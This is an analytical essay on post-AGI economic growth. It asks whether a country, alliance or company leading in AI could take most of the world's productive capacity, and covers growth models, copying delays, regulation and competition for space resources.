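The main disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do 95% of the work. Historically, about 2% of the remaining human tasks have been automated each year, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). At that rate, automating 95% of the tasks people do now would take about 150 years, compared with about 13 years at a rate of 20%.

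Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on past automation and find only a slow acceleration. They project that output will be 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060. They stress that these numbers are preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines had taken over at different times.

Bayesian Investor replies that AI is more general than earlier machines, so it could automate the remaining tasks much faster. This is plausible, but past data cannot settle it because no earlier machine could do most human jobs. The economist Phil Trammell also points out in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that a forecast that leaves out a bottleneck can be too high or too low. The bottleneck might slow future growth, but it might also have slowed past growth, in which case removing it could raise growth more than past data suggest.

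### Who would want so many goods?

A factory owner will not keep expanding unless someone wants what the factories make. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If people could afford the goods, that would be enough demand for a little over three doublings of output. Further growth would require new consumer wants, such as custom-built mansions, or governments that wanted ever more weapons.

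Governments could also restrict automation. Binder accepts that regulation would slow automation but doubts that it could stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. If one American state banned automated factories, investors could build them in the next. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban by one country would be permanent, but delays of years or even decades are still possible. If the few countries that can make advanced chips agreed to restrict them, others would find it hard to automate on their own.

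### Why most economists expect modest growth

Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Jones's essay gives reasons to expect modest effects for at least a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). These estimates are compatible with Binder's calculation because he works out what would happen after full automation and does not predict when it will arrive.

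In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Jones and Tonetti are a partial exception. In one of their scenarios, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, but for the first 75 years output is almost the same as in a scenario where people always keep some of the work. They disagree with Binder mostly about timing, as Coey (2026) also notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Economists who take weak links seriously may not expect a visible explosion until after 2100.

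The yearly doubling requires machines to do the work of mining, construction, manufacturing and power generation, along with the services those industries buy. People could still do other jobs, such as childcare or singing. AI-directed human labour could produce a one-time increase in output without capable robots, but continued doubling depends on robots that can replace nearly all the workers in heavy industry.

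*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted it thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder's data come from factories that people run, and humanoid robots still do very little factory work.

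## Would an early lead in productive capacity grow or shrink?

The first country to automate its industry will keep the same proportional lead if every economy then grows at the same steady rate. Its lead will widen if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, and narrow if latecomers copy its technology quickly enough. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

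### A head start under steady growth

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one automates two years before the other. Its output doubles every year while the other country's hardly grows, so after two years it is four times as large. Then the other country automates too. From that point both double every year, and the leader stays exactly four times as large, with 80% of their combined output. In general, the leader is larger by a factor of

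2^(head start / doubling time)

A country that is already large could gain a majority of world output in this way. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If American output doubled every year while the rest of the world's stayed constant, the US share would pass half after about 19 months, when its output had tripled and matched the rest of the world's, and would reach 57% after two years.

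But no economy could immediately start doubling every year. Binder expects the first doubling to take about five years. At that pace, a two-year head start would raise the American share from 25% to only about 31%.

### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson argues that growth after full automation could be superexponential. A larger economy can pay for more robots and more AI researchers, so it improves its technology more quickly and grows faster than a smaller one. He illustrates the idea with the formula

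Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. When kY0t reaches 1, the formula divides by zero and output becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a blow-up.

Take two economies that start at 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other. If the larger one begins by growing at 3% a year, it reaches its blow-up after 33 years, and the smaller one after 50. After 30 years the leader has covered 90% of its time but the follower only 60%, so their outputs are

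60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100

| Years passed | Leader's output (yearly growth) | Follower's output (yearly growth) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (3%) | 40 (2%) | 60% |
| 17 | 120 (6%) | 60 (3%) | 67% |
| 30 | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 (300%) | 118 (6%) | 98% |

Faster growth at the start would bring all these dates forward without changing the shares.

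The follower is on the same path as the leader, about 17 years behind. It reaches the leader's starting output of 60 in year 17. The delay stays constant, but the leader's output grows by a larger factor over each successive 17 years, so the follower's share keeps shrinking.

Real growth would stop short of the blow-up because nothing physical can become infinite. According to a technical note by Coefficient Giving, the size of a takeoff depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

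The future of the lead depends on whether the economies first reach a limit on growth rate or a limit on resources. If both can eventually double once a year but never faster, the follower is still 17 years behind when it reaches that speed, so it settles at about 1/100,000 of the leader's size. If the leader instead runs out of energy or materials, it stops growing and the follower catches up. The second outcome seems more likely, since an economy would need enormous resources to become 100,000 times as large as its rival. Davidson also expects others to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless it has used its lead to take new resources, such as those in space.

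### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade benefit from each other's size, so the economies in the formula should be trading blocs. Suppose everyone automates at the same time and the United States, with 25% of world output, stops trading with other countries, while the countries producing the other 75% continue to trade with each other. By the time those countries are 90% of the way to their blow-up, the American share of world output has fallen below 5%.

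Davidson accepts this objection and now argues that a country or bloc can outgrow the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade with the rest, or accept only deals that keep it on course to dominate. With less than half, it could not credibly threaten to stop trading, because the others would grow faster without it.

He thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output if it leads in AI. He compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Today the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is 1:3. He multiplies the American side by eight, which gives 8:3, or about 73% of the total. The arithmetic is correct and slightly cautious, since Britain's ratio to everyone else went from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of 8.6, which would take the US to 74%. The same method would take China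 from 20% to about two-thirds.

The comparison with Britain is weaker. Britain's rise took 400 years and began more than two centuries before the industrial revolution. If Britain's share had already doubled when the first factories opened, for example, industrialisation would explain only a factor of four, and the US would reach 57% of world output. With a factor below three, the US would not reach half. Britain also never came close to producing half of the world's output, partly because other countries built their own factories.

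An alliance might not need such a rise. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output, though they would fall below half if Australia alone stayed out. These figures also include services such as haircuts and legal advice, which do not help to build more machines. China's share of the industries that do is probably larger than its share of total output, since its factories install 59% of the world's new industrial robots.

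### Could the leader do without everyone else?

No country makes everything that growth requires, so a country that stopped trading would lose output at once. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States produced more than half of world output before the break, it would still do so afterwards. Recovering from such a loss takes 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, 19 months if it doubles yearly, and seven weeks if it doubles monthly. A government that wanted to dominate might accept that loss, although Davidson thinks it would more likely reduce its trade gradually.

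This assumes that the break hurts everyone equally and only once. A missing input could instead slow the leader's growth for years. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output but, without Dutch chipmaking machines, doubles its output every 18 months while the rest of the world doubles its output every year. After three years, the leader's output has grown fourfold and the rest of the world's eightfold, so the leader's share has fallen to 43%. A supplier like ASML could also hold out for a large part of the gains if it expected a rival to have similar AI six months later.

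An alliance that included the Netherlands and Japan would have most of the inputs for chips, but its members might not trust one another. Among 100 people with equal output, for example, 51 could cut off the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first 51.

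Davidson gives several reasons why the risk of a later split might not stop an alliance from trying to outgrow the rest of the world. People stage coups even though a successful coup sets an example for the next one. Members of an alliance might share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives no smaller group grounds to exclude the rest. AI might let members make binding promises never to split. If a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing, but the one about government applies only to a single country, and no country now has half of world output.

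### What a delay costs

Followers have a great advantage because they can copy what the leader had to invent. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to the view that an early lead would grow, but is also least sure how strong it is. If a follower adopts everything the leader does after a constant delay, it grows as fast as the leader but stays smaller by an amount that depends on how quickly output doubles.

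| Output doubles every | Follower one year behind | Follower four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2% smaller | 1% smaller |
| 1 year | Half the size | 21% smaller |
| 3 months | 1/16 of the size | 60% smaller |
| 1 month | 1/4,096 of the size | 1/16 of the size |

Copying the leader keeps countries close in output only if it speeds up as much as growth does. If output doubles every 30 years, a country ten years behind produces 21% less than the leader. If output doubled every year, the same country would have to cut its lag to four months to stay that close.

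Binder calculates a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, a follower one year behind would still have a third of the two countries' combined output, so the leader would be far from economic domination. With a doubling time of a month, the same delay would leave the follower with about 1/4,000 of the combined output, too little to compete.

### How quickly countries have copied so far

In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. Japan and South Korea took decades to close most of the gap, and by 2022 China's output per person was still about a third of America's. Followers could catch up this slowly because the leader's output took about 30 years to double.

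Ideas about AI have spread much faster. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved when it used more compute on each question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. For its R1 model, DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its answers and use them to train their own models. Open-weight models spread even faster, since anyone with enough chips can run them from the day they are released.

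But chips are much harder to copy than training methods, as China's lack of EUV machines shows. A country could therefore be months behind in AI models and many years behind in the chips that run them. If output depended mainly on how many chips a country had, the delay in chips would determine its share of output.

Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Coefficient Giving cites a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, which found that inventions now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet reached them only about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use a technology has widened. For production, intensity of use matters more than arrival, because a single robot adds little to a country's output.

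### Would the delay itself shrink?

AI could speed up copying as well as invention. Copiers already have an advantage over the inventor of a robot because they can take a finished one apart. If AI made invention 100 times faster and followers had AI of similar quality, there is no obvious reason why copying would speed up less.

The model in Coefficient Giving's note also suggests that delays would shrink. In that model, companies automate a task once a machine costs less than a worker, and machines keep getting cheaper. Followers wait longer because their wages are lower and their machines cost more to buy and run. The delay is

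halving time of machine costs × log2(follower's cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years, a country whose ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times the leader's automates each task about ten years later. If costs halved every year, the delay would be a little over three years. But investors might move their money to the leader, where returns were higher, which would make borrowing more expensive elsewhere and increase the follower's disadvantage.

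Some readers of Davidson's essay think he underestimates the leader's advantage. If only one country had advanced AI, engineers elsewhere would have to reverse-engineer its robots at human speed, and by the time they understood a design, the leader would have replaced it with a better one. These readers also expect automated companies to leak fewer secrets. Employees can leak secrets by changing jobs, talking to friends or, in a few cases, spying. If AI systems did the research, far fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and a company could probably control what the systems told outsiders more easily than it can control thousands of employees.

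Much AI knowledge is already private. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) contrasts AI with many earlier technologies, which came from publicly funded research that poorer countries could use more easily.

But spying and gossip may be a small part of how technology spreads. Companies also reveal a great deal when they publish results and sell products, and they would still want customers. A company could keep its best systems for itself and sell older ones, but a competitor with equally good systems might then sell better ones. The argument about leaks is therefore strongest if the leading country has only one advanced AI company, or if its government controls all of them.

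How much the leader gains also depends on whether its advantage in AI lasts long enough for it to build factories. Suppose the United States had AGI for six months before anyone else, and other economies did not grow in that time. Its share of world output would rise from 25% to 32% if its output doubled every year, and to 96% if its output doubled every month. Binder's calculations do not support monthly doubling soon after full automation, so a six-month lead in AI would probably not be enough to gain a dominant share of world output unless AI systems improved industrial technology extraordinarily fast.

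The leader could try to prolong its advantage by banning exports. Davidson thinks this would take a very large government effort. A company has no reason to care how much its foreign customers learn, so the government would have to stop many sales that both buyer and seller wanted. The ban would exclude other democracies as well as rivals.

Such a ban is harder because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. The first robot factories would then be spread around the world, and each would tend to build the next ones nearby. Davidson thinks a government would accept the cost of preventing this only in special cases. One is an American alliance against authoritarian states, and export controls on chips are already a step in that direction. Another is a small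 group that had seized power.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Economists have long had a reason to expect poorer countries to grow faster. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, capital flows from rich countries to poor ones (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian 2026, *Research: We Were Wrong About Convergence*). Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so each new machine adds a lot to output. If machines no longer need workers, this reason to expect faster growth disappears.

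Korinek and Stiglitz show how a country could even lose income. In one of their models, the world produces its goods from capital K and labour L:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here α is the capital share, and it rises when machines take over some of the workers' tasks. Suppose K is twice L in the model's units, and α rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Output per worker then rises 7%, from 2^0.3 = 1.23 to 2^0.4 = 1.32. The wage is the workers' share of this output, and it falls 8%, from 0.7 × 1.23 = 0.86 to 0.6 × 1.32 = 0.79. A country that lives by exporting goods made with cheap labour therefore becomes 8% poorer, even though the world as a whole becomes richer.

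The loss might be temporary. Higher returns encourage people to build more machines, and in a model with only capital and labour this usually raises wages above their old level in the end. Wages can stay lower if the gains go to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore say only that convergence between rich and poor countries could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed". They also doubt that others could repeat South Korea's path, which began with cheap factory labour and used what the country learned to make more complex goods. China has already made that change, and they think it could be among the winners.

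Trammell and Patel go further and argue that in a fully automated world, each country's income per person would, to a first approximation, stay proportional to the capital per person it started with. Poor countries could grow as fast as rich ones but would never close the gap. Countries with oil or sunny deserts might still gain some ground, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

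Low wages could also delay automation in poor countries. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer would save $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

Coefficient Giving's main scenario assumes that frontier economies automate over 15 years, end up growing at about 18% a year, and stay ten years ahead of developing countries. By the end of the period it covers, average incomes in developing countries are higher than today but about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, because ten years of 18% growth multiplies incomes by about 5.2. The scenario also assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they could not, countries with many young workers might gain from exporting goods that still required human labor.

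Partial automation might affect the relative size of countries' economies much less than full automation would. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses a model of 17 regions in which each country decides every year whether to adopt the best automation technology available to it. In earlier simulations of this kind, a rising capital share made little difference to which economies would be largest in 2100, while assumptions about productivity growth made a large difference. But the arguments for an ever-widening lead require machines to replace all human workers, which those simulations did not allow.

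### Could states that force high investment outgrow the rest?

Countries that reinvested more than others would grow relative to them. Today a higher saving rate makes a country richer but does not permanently speed up its growth, which comes mainly from better technology. Trammell and Patel point out that in a fully automated economy, the saving rate affects the growth rate directly.

In the earlier example of an economy that makes only machines, the growth rate was 0.7 a year with full reinvestment and 0.35 with half. A state that reinvested 90% would grow at 0.63. If the high-saving state starts with 20% of world output, roughly China's share, and everyone else reinvests half, it overtakes all the others combined in

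ln(80/20) / (0.63 − 0.35) ≈ 5 years.

Authoritarian governments may find it easier to force people to save this much. The Loop's *Playing the long game* gives the example of a regime that bans popular consumer goods so that people save more. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

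The historical evidence on autocracies is mixed. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study of most countries over 200 years, concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do better than democracies. It suggests that autocratic leaders rely on different supporters, have different security concerns, and can use policies that democratic leaders cannot. For total output, the evidence favours democracy. MIT Technology Review's *Democracy dividend* describes research co-written by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which found that countries that became democratic had 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise, an advantage of about 0.7% a year.

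Both results can be true because a government can build steel mills quickly and still neglect health and education, which Acemoglu thinks democracies invest in more broadly. In a fully automated economy, steel mills would matter more for growth, and workers' education much less. Part of democracy's past advantage might therefore disappear.

Growth also varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, calls this an "autocratic gamble", because autocracies have produced both very good and very bad growth. If the world had several large autocracies, one success would be enough for a single state to pull ahead, even if most of them did badly.

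Democracies might reinvest almost as much as authoritarian states without compelling anyone to, since Binder's estimates of voluntary reinvestment range from half of output to nearly all of it. If both sides reinvested 90% of output, the authoritarian state would gain no advantage from its power to compel reinvestment.

Countries can also grow by attracting foreign investment. Suppose two countries have equal capital and investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that this country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, and after no more than a year at a 100% return. A democracy that protected investors' property could attract this money more easily than a state that might seize it.

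China is still the strongest candidate for growth through forced investment, because it already has so many of the world's robots and factories. It could lose the race to AGI and still grow faster if it could soon buy or copy the AI it needed. But it would also need enough chips to run that AI, which have been the hardest part of the technology for it to copy.

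## Who could come to hold most of the world's productive capacity, and could they keep it?

Most of the world's productive capacity could end up with one country, a group of allies, one company, or many companies based in the same country. A single company is the least likely, because its factories would have to double about once a month while nobody else had comparable AI. Rivals would probably catch up with any leader once its technology could improve no further. The leader could stay ahead if by then it had taken resources that others could not match, the largest of which is the Sun's energy.

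### Four forms of concentration

A country would hold most of the capacity if most of the world's factories, robots and data centres stood on its territory. Davidson argues that it would need to produce more than half of world output and keep its technology from spreading. A small country would need an enormous head start in AI. One reader of the Forethought essay, writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if Israel had superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) six months before anyone else, it might be mass-producing advanced robots while the United States was still converting its first factories. But the reader assumes that nobody attacks or blockades Israel, and concedes that the United States would soon catch up if it had more than ten times as much compute.

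A bloc of allies could start from a stronger position, because the United States and its main allies already produce about half of world output. Each member would still control the factories in its territory and could leave. The bloc would therefore need common rules on what its companies may sell to outsiders, and enough trust that no member expected the others to cut it off later.

A single company would avoid this problem, because its managers can refuse any sale that helps a competitor. But it would have to acquire factories, and AI developers own almost none today.

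The last form could arise without anyone planning it. If American companies led in AI, they could end up owning plants all over the world, under different governments, because most factories and workers are outside the United States.

### When owner and factory are in different countries

In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in a German factory how to build robots. Suppose the factory earns €100 million a year before it pays for AI and taxes, and Germany taxes profits at 30%. The table shows who gets the money, in millions of euros.

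| Arrangement | German government | German owner | American AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company owns the factory | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A German firm owns it, and competing AI companies charge 10 | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| A German firm owns it, and the only AI company charges 90 | 3 | 7 | 90 |

The factory is in Germany in all three cases, so the German government could inspect it, regulate it or seize it. But a monopoly price for AI would leave Germany with almost nothing to tax except the fee for the AI. An American owner could also leave Germany little to tax by charging its own factory a high price for AI.

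National statistics would also be confusing. The profits of an American-owned factory in Germany count towards German GDP, though Americans receive them. A fee paid to an American AI company counts as an import and lowers German GDP. Germany's measured output could therefore stagnate even as its factories installed many more robots.

Another LessWrong reader doubts that competition would make AI cheap for German manufacturers, because superintelligent systems might coordinate to keep prices high. The reader compares AI companies to the European traders of around 1500. Those traders competed with one another, and most of the world's workers and raw materials were outside Europe, yet Europeans took most of the gains. But they often did so by force, and Germany would be much harder to coerce.

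American companies could gain a much larger share of the world's productive physical capital by building new factories than by buying existing ones. Forethought puts the value of that capital at about $400 trillion, so buying it all at $1 trillion a year would take 400 years. But if the world's capital doubled every year, seven-eighths of it would be new after three years. Companies that built 60% of the new capital would then own more than half of the total, even if they had owned nothing at the start.

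### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson's scenario begins with a company that gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps because it is the first to automate its own research. It might prolong the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Before a competitor catches up, the company has to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns.

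Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. This is already more than the $770 billion that the five American hyperscalers might together invest in 2026. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

which is more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

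| Starting capital | Length of monopoly | Capital doubles every | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | Month | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 3 months | $8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | Year | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | Month | $16 trillion |

Davidson expected capital to double about once a year immediately after AGI. At that rate, the company would finish with only 0.4% of the world's capital.

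The calculation also leaves out growth in everyone else's capital. This hardly matters at today's growth rates. But if the company's competitors could double their capital every year, they would have $673 trillion after nine months, and the company would not overtake them by then even if it doubled its capital every month. Competitors might grow this fast by renting the company's AI, which the company would want to rent out to pay for its factories.

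Counting the full $400 trillion is another simplification, and it makes the task look harder than it is. Much of that total is things like shops and offices, which are little use for making machines. If only a tenth of it is useful for that, the company would need to reach $40 trillion, which would take a little over five months of monthly doubling.

Davidson later decided that he had started measuring the company's lead too early. AI systems might improve their own software very quickly for a period without needing more chips, and the company would keep pulling ahead until this progress slowed. Rivals could reach roughly the same level of AI only after that. If they still owned more factories by then, they would also learn more from running them and would improve their machines faster. The company would therefore have to overtake them in factories before they caught up in AI. But it would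 start with much better AI than Davidson had first assumed, and with more time to experiment on robots.

This made him think a company's success was more plausible, though he would still bet against it. The scenarios he finds most plausible involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots whose number doubles monthly at first and then faster. To go from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months, capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

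A LessWrong reader pointed out how much acceleration could help. Suppose the company's capital starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 2.4 months, and the growth rate itself doubles with every three doublings of capital. Growth would become infinite after 10.4 months, and after nine months $1 trillion would have become

$1 trillion / (1 − 9/10.4)^3 ≈ $410 trillion

But this still requires growth to begin five times as fast as Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI.

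### Would other companies cooperate?

The reader who gave the example of Israel thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world mainly through trade. It could sell drugs, games, software and advice while keeping its best technology to itself, and spend the income on raw materials and labour to build its own robot factories. Once the factories could supply everything they needed, the company would no longer need customers.

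Davidson replies that suppliers such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the gains by waiting for a rival with similar AI. The reader suggests ways around this, such as hacking ASML, buying it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to help build the machines elsewhere. Davidson doubts hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep their most valuable information on computers without internet access and in their employees' heads. ASML's factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so he thinks even a superintelligent competitor would need months to replace the factories.

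These months matter because the plan has to succeed before a rival catches up. Davidson accepts that ASML would have much less bargaining power if the AI company could stop anyone else from developing superintelligent AI for years, for example by sabotage. He calls this the reader's strongest argument. The length of the monopoly therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the factories.

### How close is any company to a monopoly?

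Leads in AI have been short. Davidson puts recent ones at about three months, a third of the lead he gave his hypothetical company. OpenAI started the current boom with ChatGPT in 2022, but by May 2026 Epoch AI treated both OpenAI and Anthropic as leaders. It considered Google DeepMind behind them in coding but still competitive. Openly available models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind in quality.

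Income can shift just as quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. This growth shows that a leader can lose ground to a newer company, but also that one company can grow very fast when customers prefer its models.

Compute is still spread among many users. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind may have used as many or more. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute every year while the world's total tripled, it would need more than five years to hold half of it. A merger would be faster, as would a government decision to pool the country's compute in one project. One LessWrong reader thinks a leading company could persuade the government to do this by warning of competition with China. The company's managers might then run the project.

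### Companies that own several steps

A vertically integrated company owns several successive steps of production. Integration would make a company less dependent on suppliers like ASML, and that dependence is one of the main obstacles in Davidson's scenario.

Google designs its own AI chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and trains leading models. It also wants to put solar-powered data centres in orbit, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026). But it relies on other companies to manufacture its chips.

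Elon Musk's companies cover more of the steps. UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* describes how they have been combining. The AI developer xAI bought the social network X in 2025, SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. SpaceX now has rockets, communications satellites and data centres, while Tesla has batteries, the Optimus humanoid robot and car factories that made 1.65 million cars last year. They are also planning Terafab, a joint chip project that Musk hopes will begin volume production by late 2028, according to Business Standard's *Why Musk backs a $3.5 trillion Tesla-SpaceX merger and what it means* (2026).

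In October 2026 Musk said merging SpaceX and Tesla was a good idea. Both boards had formed special committees to consider it without him, because he owns shares in both companies. According to The Information's *Elon Musk’s Terafab Blurs the Line Between SpaceX and Tesla*, the companies are expected to put a proposal to shareholders by the end of the year.

The merged company would be worth about $3.5 trillion, much of which reflects investors' expectations of future profits. Even if all of it were machinery, it would be less than 1% of the world's physical capital. Several of the steps are also weak so far. Terafab has not produced chips in volume, few of Tesla's robots have left testing, and SpaceXAI used the least compute of the five large developers. SpaceX, however, is the world's dominant launch provider, which could matter a great deal if industry moves into space.

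### What governments could do

Governments can prevent some concentration of productive capacity. The United States, Europe and China could each raise objections to a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Behind Elon Musk’s plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). A company that operates in many countries has to satisfy several regulators, some of which answer to rival governments.

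Breaking up a company takes much longer. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company didn't split up until 1984. A case that long would be too slow to stop a company that could outgrow the world in nine months, although judges can order a company to pause a takeover much sooner.

Seizure is faster but legally harder. When President Truman seized the American steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress's approval. Congress could pass a law to allow seizure. A government could also stop export licences or cut off a data centre's electricity.

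Davidson expects the company to resist by lobbying, fighting in court and making the government depend on its services. He also thinks the government would have very strong reasons to intervene, since the company could use its factories to make weapons. But officials who feared a foreign rival might prefer to support the company and share in its gains. The outcome would then be more like one country outgrowing the world, with the company and the government arguing over who was in charge.

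A company that spread its plants across many countries would lose less if any one government seized its property, but more governments could tax it or make demands. Any concentration of capacity that relies on plants abroad has this weakness.

### How long would a lead last?

Other countries could catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology or run short of energy on Earth. Sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use now, so energy use could double about 13 times before reaching that limit.

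The leader could stay ahead by taking new resources before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. Russia later lost much of that advantage, but the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

Space contains far more energy than any territory on Earth. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, and the Earth's disc catches only a tiny part of it:

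(Earth's radius / distance to the Sun)² / 4 = (6,371 km / 149.6 million km)² / 4 ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion

Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so anyone who collected a thousandth of that output would have about two million times as much energy as Earth receives. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Earth's share as two billionths, which is about four times too high.)

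The usual proposal for collecting the Sun's energy is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to make the first panels, which would power more mining and more panels. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. The estimate also depends on self-reproducing factories in space, and nobody has yet built such a factory even on Earth. A commenter on the essay says that today's space researchers are about as close to one as a medieval blacksmith was to a modern car plant.

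### Would the first to arrive take more than its share?

A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the Sun's energy, because other countries would see the danger and claim their own shares. In that case, Davidson says, expansion into space would not make any country dominant, but it could make an existing lead permanent. A country that had temporarily reached 90% of world output could claim 90% of the new resources, and other countries could not win them back by copying its technology.

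A head start could give the leader more than that. Suppose two countries are equally large and always have equally good technology, but one starts building solar panels five years before the other. If each doubles its panels every year, the first always has 2^5, or 32, times as many as the second. By the time they have claimed all the sunlight, the first has 97% of it.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* expresses the same advantage in money. After four years of growth, the first mover's panels cover about 80 times their original area. If it began with $500 million, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it. The paper treats this as a serious barrier, but Microsoft alone spent $110 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. A large country could afford to catch up if it noticed in time and could launch enough equipment. The first mover might try to pass off its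 panels as ordinary asteroid mining, though the paper gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and probably not for long.

Panels closer to the Sun would also shade those farther out, so a country with more heat-resistant panels could take sunlight from one that had arrived first. This would weaken the first mover's advantage but might still leave a single winner.

A commenter makes a more basic objection to the idea of a long head start. Anyone able to build self-reproducing factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, and countries with that technology would already be racing to expand rather than waiting five years. Davidson adds that one country might outgrow the others on Earth before space mattered, in which case the race for the Sun's energy would only confirm its lead.

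A company or country that reached space first might also be able to keep others from leaving Earth, since its rivals would still have to lift everything against Earth's gravity. It could, for example, scatter debris in orbit to block their launches. If a rocket hit seven pieces on average and any hit destroyed it, only about one launch in 1,100 would get through. *Could space debris block access to outer space* suggests that debris matters much less than it first seemed, though there may be better ways to block launches. In the near term, a dominant launch company could refuse to carry its competitors' equipment.

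### What the law permits

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space or celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, using them or occupying them. It also lets all countries explore and use space, and makes each government responsible for authorising and supervising its own companies. A country therefore may not annex an asteroid or let one of its companies do so on its behalf.

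The law is less clear on whether someone may keep what they mine from an asteroid. A 2015 American law lets American citizens own and sell such material. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, also state that mining is not in itself appropriation. They allow "safety zones" around mining sites to prevent interference, which could in practice keep others out if good sites are scarce.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* goes too far in claiming that it is now completely legal to take over the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. Its argument is that mining asteroids, making panels and collecting sunlight each have legal precedents. But existing spacecraft collect a trivial amount of sunlight and leave the rest for others. A swarm that captured most of it would make other countries' freedom to use space nearly worthless, and they could reasonably call that appropriation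 by use.

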